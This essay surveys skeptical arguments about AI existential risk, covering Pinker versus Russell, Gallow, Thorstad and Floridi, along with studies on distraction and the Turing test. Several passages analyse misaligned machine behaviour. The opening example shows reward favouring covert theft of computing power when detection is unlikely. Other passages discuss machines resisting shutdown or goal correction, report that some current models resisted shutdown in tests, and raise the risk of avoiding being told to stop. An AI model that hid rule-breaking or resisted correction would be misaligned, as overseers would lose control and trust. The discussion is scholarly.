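For example, suppose a system earns a reward of 6 for doing a job honestly and 10 if it takes extra computing power without permission, but loses 20 if someone catches it. If it takes the power openly and has a 90% chance of being caught, its average reward is 10 − 18 = −8. If it does so quietly and has a 10% chance of being caught, its average is 10 − 2 = 8, which is more than the reward for honest work. Training with this feedback would therefore favor quiet theft. Closer supervision would solve the problem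 in this example if it raised the chance of catching quiet theft above 20%, because honest work would then earn a higher average reward.

Pinker later put more weight on testing, saying that engineers should test any system before giving it control over anything. Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed an error in its arithmetic. Tests easily miss rare faults. If a system fails in one situation out of a million, engineers who test 100,000 situations have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. That is tolerable for most products, since people can recall a faulty chip, but it would be much worse with a machine that could prevent its own recall.

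Even without the forecast, Pinker's answer is a good account of how people might make weak or moderately capable systems safe, but it doesn't show that they could do the same for a system able to hide its faults or resist repair. Russell told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or restrict further development. But he thought this depended on discussing the possible failures openly, as nuclear engineers do.

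### Pinker's later statements

Pinker repeated his case in the 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he treated fear of AI as part of a wider pessimism. In an excerpt published in Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*, he writes that when pessimists have to admit that life is improving, they reply that catastrophe is coming anyway. He says they compare humanity to a man who falls off a roof and says "So far so good" as he passes each floor.

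In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Pinker separated two kinds of scenario. In the first, machines have a will to power. He rejected this idea, as he had in 2015, and Russell said he knew of no serious thinker who believed in that danger. In the second, a machine pursues a single goal without regard to side effects. It might give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer, or flood a town while regulating the water behind a dam.

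Pinker called this second kind of scenario "self-refuting." He argued that even a stupid artifact like a car has several goals, since it has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. A machine pursuing one goal regardless of everything else, he wrote, would be "self-evidently unintelligent." But this contradicts his own claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence, which implies that having only one doesn't make a machine less intelligent. His better point was that designers would have to be idiots to give an untested system control of the planet's infrastructure.

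Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring," because any list of goals is a way of ranking possible futures and will leave something out. Nobody would think to include the color of the sky, he said, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Russell also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. LeCun had said that someone would have to be extremely stupid to put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about Facebook's use of clicks as an objective, LeCun answered that the company had dropped it years before because it was the incorrect objective. The story shows that capable engineers can make this mistake on a global scale. It also supports Pinker, because the company noticed the mistake and corrected it. The company could do so because the software had no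 means of resisting.

Pinker also complained that clever people were using their "worry budget" on AI when they could be working on climate change, pandemics or nuclear war. He objected to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, since the same reasoning would require precautions against "toxic killer gerbils." Russell replied that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether that was a good idea. Pinker is right that a probability above zero isn't enough to justify concern, but investment in AI on that scale is evidence that the probability isn't tiny in the way it is for gerbils.

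Pinker was harsher by 2023. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described discussions of the threat as "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI, and accused participants of building a chain of abstract reasoning while "throwing in one dubious assumption after another."

### Gallow's random desires

Some philosophers have closely examined one step in that reasoning, from what would be useful to a machine to what the machine will do. They defend the question "Why would it want to?" better than Pinker did.

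In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires, and asks which actions she is likely to choose if she is perfectly rational. He separates the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him reach his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk.

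Gallow proves that for any two options in a single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. But he does find that she is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to preserve her own desires in many decisions, and to pick options that allow her more choices later.

The last of these biases can be large. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is her favorite only one time in ten, so she turns it down nine times in ten. Being switched off is rather like having to take the first prize, because both end her later choices.

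Gallow gives two reasons not to conclude that a superintelligent AI with random desires would get rid of humanity. A world without people might offer it fewer choices, since other agents force more decisions on it. And a bias toward having more choices is not a bias toward survival. Suppose the AI can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Nearly all its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so it is more likely to play.

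This argument's main weakness as reassurance is that engineers don't choose a machine's desires at random. A random sample contains as many desires to avoid calculating pi as to calculate it. Engineers want machines that produce results, often over long periods, and survival and resources are useful for many more of those goals than of randomly chosen ones. Gallow grants that training a machine for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but he sets this possibility aside. The possibility could also help his case, since designers who can shape a machine's goals might give it some regard for people.

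Gallow also concedes that Sia may be unlikely to let people shut her down to change her desires. This matters for Pinker's question because being able to correct a machine's goals is one of the most important safeguards people could have.

### Other doubts about convergence

Southan, Ward and Semler reject even the claim about preserving goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. In a discussion of the paper, a commenter replied that this was a debate over words. The commenter feared machines that care about something the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, whatever philosophers call that attitude. Omohundro's chess robot supports the reply, since it would resist becoming a checkers player even if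 dropping chess wouldn't be irrational.

The claim that resources "promote" most goals depends on an account of what it is to promote a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the leading accounts do not support the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks it may have little predictive value, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He considers it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Doubts about this claim are therefore more reassuring about less capable systems than about a superintelligence.

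Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal realization:** things such as power would help a wide range of agents reach their goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

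Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine with several goals might hold back for similar reasons. The case for catastrophe depends on the last claim on the list, and he says the usual arguments don't establish it.

He also tested Russell's cancer example on GPT-4o, a language model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. This supports Pinker's view that an intelligent system would not take such an instruction so literally, but it is weak evidence about behavior, because a system can describe the right action without reliably choosing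 it.

Thorstad's most inventive argument concerns a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that most ways of assigning rewards favor keeping options open. Suppose a machine can either switch itself off permanently or move to any of three other states and stay there. If we shuffle four different rewards among these four states, the highest lands on "off" in a quarter of the arrangements, and a machine that seeks the highest reward will keep running in the rest.

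Thorstad replaces the "off" state with "Dreamland," a network of harmless states that the machine can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states, the highest of the 103 rewards is in Dreamland about 97% of the time. If counting states predicts behavior, engineers could make most machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If it doesn't, because a sensible machine would treat these states as much the same, then the original count is also weak evidence about shutdown.

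This is a strong objection to arguments that rely on counting, but Omohundro's doesn't. The chess robot wins no games in Dreamland, so it has as much reason to stay out of Dreamland as to stay switched on.

In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that a machine's other goals, such as respect for human preferences, might outweigh its reason to resist shutdown, especially when continuing to operate would cause a catastrophe. In tests, some current models have resisted shutdown in some situations, although clearer instructions often reduce or eliminate the resistance.

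Thorstad compares a machine that accepts shutdown to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. A machine might similarly prefer to keep working unless someone tells it to stop. This is a better answer to Omohundro than the iPhone or the bee, because it describes a goal that includes obedience. But a dog that obeys every command may still learn to eat where its owner can't see it, so designers would also have to make sure the machine didn't avoid being told to stop.

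Thorstad thinks the technical solutions researchers have proposed carry a high "safety tax," meaning they make systems perform worse. He takes this as a reason to find out how serious the resistance is before adopting them. But a high safety tax also weakens Pinker's comparison with table saws. If a safeguard makes a product much less useful, a company with competitors has a reason to leave it out, and common sense may not be enough to make the company include it.

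## Luciano Floridi's case against both believers and disbelievers

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the Oxford Internet Institute, didn't expect intelligent machines to be built at all, whereas Pinker expected engineers to make them safe. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* (2015), Floridi compares the two sides of the debate to rival churches. Singularitarians believe in "true AI," meaning something like HAL 9000 in *2001* or Samantha in *Her* rather than a phone's voice assistant. AItheists believe that true AI can't exist. Floridi thinks both are mistaken and that their quarrel distracts from more sensible discussion of technology.

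He attributes three dogmas to Singularitarians:

1. Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely to appear in the foreseeable future.
2. There is a major risk that it will dominate humanity.
3. People now alive have a primary responsibility to make sure that it either never appears or is benign.

The first dogma is stronger than Bostrom's claim in the case for risk, which is only that superintelligence *may* arrive this century or later. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), Floridi widened the dogma to cover people who think superintelligence is "at least not impossible." He doesn't think it is impossible either, so he accepts the weakest version of the dogma.

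Floridi also calls Singularitarianism irrefutable, like all views based on faith. That doesn't fit Kurzweil, whose prediction for 2029 anyone will be able to check. And comparing people to a church doesn't show that they are wrong, just as the origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false (to think so is the genetic fallacy).

### Horsemen, teapots and turkeys

Some believers say only that *if* superintelligence appeared, people would be in deep trouble. Floridi answers "Correct," and adds that if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, people would be in even deeper trouble. Like Nordmann, he objects that a conditional statement doesn't show how likely its condition is.

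Other believers say that superintelligence *could* develop. Floridi agrees, but only in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction. Someone who already feels unwell can reasonably say "I could be sick tomorrow." There is also no contradiction in supposing that an unknown relative has just died and left you $10 million, but you wouldn't start spending the money. In 2022 he added Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot that orbits the sun and is too small for any telescope to detect. Being unable to disprove that the teapot exists is no reason to believe in it.

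Floridi is right that bare possibility is worthless as evidence, but superintelligence has more in its favor than the teapot. Brains show that physical systems can be intelligent, and many engineers are trying to build machines that do what brains do. Floridi comes close to this point when he describes an argument with someone in his department, who said that people had once thought flying impossible, so true AI might turn out to be possible too. He replied that the same reasoning would show that people might become immortal. He is right that the inference is bad, but birds were evidence in 1850 that flight was possible, just as brains are evidence now that machine intelligence is, and there is no similar example of an immortal person.

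Finally, Floridi turns to believers who rely on Moore's law. He quotes *The Economist*, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 pounds in 2014, and joked that if the trend continued, turkeys would be as big as people in 150 years and would dwarf the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is correct, since at the same yearly rate of growth a turkey would weigh about 128 pounds after 150 years and more than 30 times as much as the Earth after 6,000.

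Floridi argues that growth often follows a *sigmoid* curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. It looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. This is a good objection to anyone who extends Moore's law forever, but whether machines could match people depends on where the curve levels off. Suppose that some ability of machines starts at 1, doubles every two years at first, and has to reach 100 to match people. If it follows a sigmoid curve that levels off at 1,000, it passes 100 after about 13.6 years, only four months later than if it had grown exponentially. If the curve levels off at 50, it never reaches 100. Turkeys are a persuasive example because we know roughly how big a bird can get, but nobody knows the corresponding limit for machines.

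### What Floridi concedes

By answering "Correct," Floridi conceded the conclusion that the orthogonality thesis, the convergence thesis and the difficulty of control were meant to support. In 2022 he strengthened the answer to "Correct. Absolutely" and stressed that people *would* be in trouble, not merely that they could be. Bostrom was less pessimistic, since he thought extremely good outcomes were also possible. Floridi doesn't discuss either thesis or explain where the trouble would come from.

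This means he can't use the other skeptics' replies. He can't say, as Pinker did, that an intelligent machine would have no reason to harm anyone, or, as Searle did, that it would have no motives. He can't rely on superintelligence being far off either. In 2022 he criticized experts who say "not yet" or "not for a long time," and called such answers friendly fire. If machines like the Terminator were only a long way off, he wrote, "we should panic. Immediately." He said the real answer was "not now, not never." Brooks's estimate of a few hundred years would therefore not have reassured him. His whole case depends on superintelligence being so implausible that people can treat it as something that will never happen.

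His argument for this in 2015 was short:

1. Nobody has any idea how to begin engineering true AI, partly because people understand so little about their own brains and intelligence.
2. So true AI is utterly implausible.
3. So any concern about superintelligence is "laughable."

The first step supports "not now" much better than "never." In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine." Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same month, and the first reactor ran nine years later. The example shows that when nobody knows how to begin, we can infer little about how long the ignorance will last. It doesn't make superintelligence likely, because most things that nobody knows how to build aren't built within nine years.

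Floridi offered two further reasons in 2022. The first was that today's machines have no intelligence, and adding zeros never gives more than zero. This argument holds if "intelligence" means understanding and machines have none. If it means performing tasks well, machines have some, and Floridi himself says the amount is growing. His second reason was that nobody can explain how a conscious, intelligent, empathic being could emerge from a Turing machine. But such beings do emerge from brain cells, and nobody can fully explain how that happens either.

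The last step in Floridi's argument, from "implausible" to "laughable," depends on how implausible superintelligence is and how bad it would be. If "deep trouble" meant the death of all 8 billion people, a 1 in a billion chance would mean an expected loss of 8 lives, and a 1 in 1,000 chance would mean 8 million. Both chances are small, but only the first would justify "laughable." Floridi never says which he has in mind. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, quotes Bostrom's reply to people who won't give a number, that refusing doesn't remove the uncertainty but "would just hide it from view."

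Simeone describes Floridi's disagreement with Bostrom as one between plausibility and possibility, and thinks that for Bostrom "logical possibility is enough." This is unfair to Bostrom, who used surveys of AI researchers to estimate how likely human-level machines were. The two men really disagree about whether the chance is large enough to act on, and Floridi can't conclude that it is as low as one in a billion just because he doesn't know how to build such a machine.

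### Why Floridi also rejects Searle

Floridi says AItheists believe that AI is just computers, that computers are just Turing machines, and that Turing machines only manipulate syntax, so they can't think, know or be conscious. AItheists conclude that AI doesn't exist and can't cause any problems, so people should relax and enjoy their gadgets. Floridi names Searle as an AItheist.

Floridi agrees with much of this, including that machines aren't conscious or intelligent and don't know things as people do. But he objects that machines without any understanding already play chess better than people and predict what people will buy. He calls this a "fourth revolution" in how people see themselves. In his account, Copernicus, Darwin and Freud showed that people were not at the center of the universe, the animal kingdom or the realm of reason, and Turing removed them from the center of the world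 of information. Floridi thinks the serious risk is that people will misuse these technologies, and he identifies the problem as "H.A.L." (Humanity At Large) rather than the film computer HAL.

The creed is a caricature of the view of Searle, who agreed that someone could program robots to kill. Floridi also quotes Turing's verdict that the question whether machines can think is "too meaningless to deserve discussion." But he then answers it by saying that machines are not intelligent, which is as bad an answer as saying that they are if the question is meaningless.

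Floridi and Searle had already argued in The New York Review of Books in late 2014, after Searle reviewed Floridi's book. Floridi complained that the review portrayed him as a believer in unrealistic AI, when he was writing about ordinary devices "no cleverer than a toaster." He also said he had claimed only that people now understand the world in terms of information, not that the world in itself consists of it.

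Searle replied by quoting Floridi's claim in the book that "what is real is informational and what is informational is real." He thought this claim was false if it was about the world and trivial if it was about people's concepts of the world, because giving information is what accurate concepts do. The quotation is damaging, though less than it looks, because Floridi presents the claim as a consequence of using the word "infosphere" in its widest possible sense.

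Floridi's best argument was that Searle's division of things into observer-relative and observer-independent leaves out things that are *relational*. Whether something counts as food, for example, depends on both the substance and the organism that eats it, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because sand never counts. Searle didn't respond to this example. The relational category would also fit functional goals, such as a chess program's goal of winning, but neither man applied it to superintelligence.

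### The eggplant bet

In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said many people in AI believed that a computer was close to passing the Turing test within five years. Floridi bet against it. He would eat a plateful of eggplant, which he hated, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, before July 16, 2018.

He won. In the last contest before the deadline, in September 2017, a program called Mitsuku received the bronze medal as the most humanlike entry but didn't fool any of the judges. Mitsuku won again in 2018 and in 2019, when the organizer, AISB (2019), counted its fourth victory in a row. The contest then ended, and no one had ever won the gold medal.

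The bet was even safer than Floridi suggested. He treated the gold medal as equivalent to passing the Turing test, which uses only written conversation. But the International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a winner also had to sound and look like a person. The BBC described an easier rule, under which fooling half the judges was enough for the grand prize, but nobody won it under either rule.

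In 2022, Floridi called the Turing test "a really, very low bar" that no AI had ever cleared, and said that programs kept failing with tricks from the 1960s. Three years later, a language model passed it when researchers at the University of California, San Diego, ran the test in Turing's original form, with a judge, a person and a machine. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges decided that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. The researchers had told the models to adopt a particular persona, and the models did much worse without that instruction. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that the study has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

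This doesn't affect the bet, which specified a deadline and a particular medal. Floridi could also blame the judges. He had once been a Loebner judge, and he complained that others asked useless questions such as "Do you like ice cream?" But useless questions would leave judges guessing, and they would take the machine for the human about 50% of the time. They did so 73% of the time, which means they found the machine more convincing than the person.

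Floridi had also compared the Turing test to a driving test. Someone who fails isn't a safe driver, but someone who passes may still be an unsafe one. He can therefore accept GPT-4.5's result and still deny that it is intelligent. But he had also presented the test as a way to check whether AI was getting any closer, and he cited the repeated failures as a sign that it wasn't. If failing is evidence against progress, passing must be some evidence of progress. The result therefore counts against Floridi's view that the field had made no progress, though it is only weak evidence that superintelligence is coming.

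### The distraction argument

Floridi wrote that he used to find Singularitarianism merely funny, like wearing a tinfoil hat. He changed his mind partly because people such as Bill Gates, Hawking and Musk had joined the church, and partly because he came to think it "irresponsibly distracting." He called it a worry for rich countries, whose people forget about famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disasters. In 2022 he added that 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water. The distraction argument runs:

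1. Present problems do serious harm, and more attention to them would reduce it.
2. Concern about superintelligence takes attention away from them.
3. That attention would do more good if people gave it to the present problems.
4. So people should worry less about superintelligence, or not at all.

The figures about water support the first premise. The third depends on how likely superintelligence is, and Floridi doesn't give a probability. The second is a factual claim about how people divide their attention, and he offers no evidence for it. Simeone suggests how it might be true. She borrows the idea of "slow violence," meaning harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, and argues that sudden, spectacular disasters push slow violence into the background because they make better stories.

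Other critics say that worrying about superintelligence distracts from different problems. Dennett was concerned about clueless machines with too much authority, and later critics mostly mean the harm that AI already does. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes an editorial in *Nature* that tells people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," and asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

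Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this version of the second premise in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

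Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The P-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, and a low one means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a change.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
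|---|---|---|---|
| **AI can cause existential risks (1 to 5)** | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| **AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5)** | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| **Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10)** | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| **Immediate harms would matter (1 to 10)** | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

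The headlines made people more worried about existential risks without consistently making them less worried about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which didn't reappear in the larger third one. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, about three would have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance.

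These large experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about one danger makes people forget the other. But they measured opinions, not how people spend money or working time, and someone who rates two causes equally highly may still be able to donate to only one. They also compared risks from AI with one another, whereas Floridi was mainly worried about poverty, war and the environment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also leaves open whether institutions, as opposed to individuals, get distracted. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

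In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the argument from what critics say in the media, focusing on institutions. In this version, talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

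For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would be a distraction. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated policy debates, and in the tobacco and energy industries they usually played risks down. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported, though they accept there may be some tradeoffs. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little about existential risk.

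Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so readers may want to check the reasoning carefully. It mostly holds up as a criticism of people who claim without evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but it is weaker as proof that there is no distraction. California's deepfake laws show that politicians still dealt with present harms, but they don't show how many more laws would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction.

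Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument close to Floridi's slogan about Humanity At Large. According to this argument, AI can threaten human existence only through human failings such as carelessness or malice, so people should work on those failings and needn't study superintelligence. They reply that if every bad decision counts as a human failing, the first claim is true but trivial. People would still have to study the worst scenarios to learn which failings matter most. If engineers gave a powerful system the wrong objective, as in Russell's King Midas example, the human failing and the danger from AI would be the same problem.

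### Agency without intelligence

In a 2016 essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Floridi compared the future of AI to a dark room, in which people can panic about monsters or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. His example of furniture was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and removed 16 hours later, after users had taught it to praise Hitler. He wrote that it worked no better than kitchen paper, soaking up whatever people sent it. Tay's offensive posts were not intentional, but they show that a large company can lose control of a very simple system within a day.

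By 2022 Floridi was arguing that "agency has irreversibly and successfully divorced intelligence," meaning that machines can now do tasks that used to require intelligence without having any. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without knowing what a plate is. In his view, AlphaGo, which beat the world's best player of the board game Go, also worked without intelligence, using a database of about 30 million moves. Its successor AlphaZero needed only the rules, because it learned by playing against itself.

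Floridi concluded that people could disregard any apocalyptic vision of AI, but his account of agency makes such a vision easier to defend. He had called superintelligence implausible because nobody knows how to engineer a machine that truly thinks. If agency doesn't require thinking, engineers don't need that knowledge to build an agent. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require thinking either, and a machine that met it could have functional goals and would be an agent by Floridi's own account.

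Floridi argues that machines succeed largely because people have *enveloped* the world, adapting it to machines by filling it with sensors, data and devices. A dishwasher works because someone built a box around the plates, and it can't wash a pan left on the stove. If all machines depend on an environment that people have prepared for them, people may be able to limit what machines do by limiting that environment.

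This is a reasonable hope for many machines, but Floridi also says that the envelope keeps growing. Banks, power grids and offices already run on data that software can read and change, so a capable program might need little further preparation to do serious harm. Machines also don't always need an environment that suits them. In the 2025 Turing test, judges tried to tell the program from a person in ordinary conversation, and the program did better than the people it competed against.
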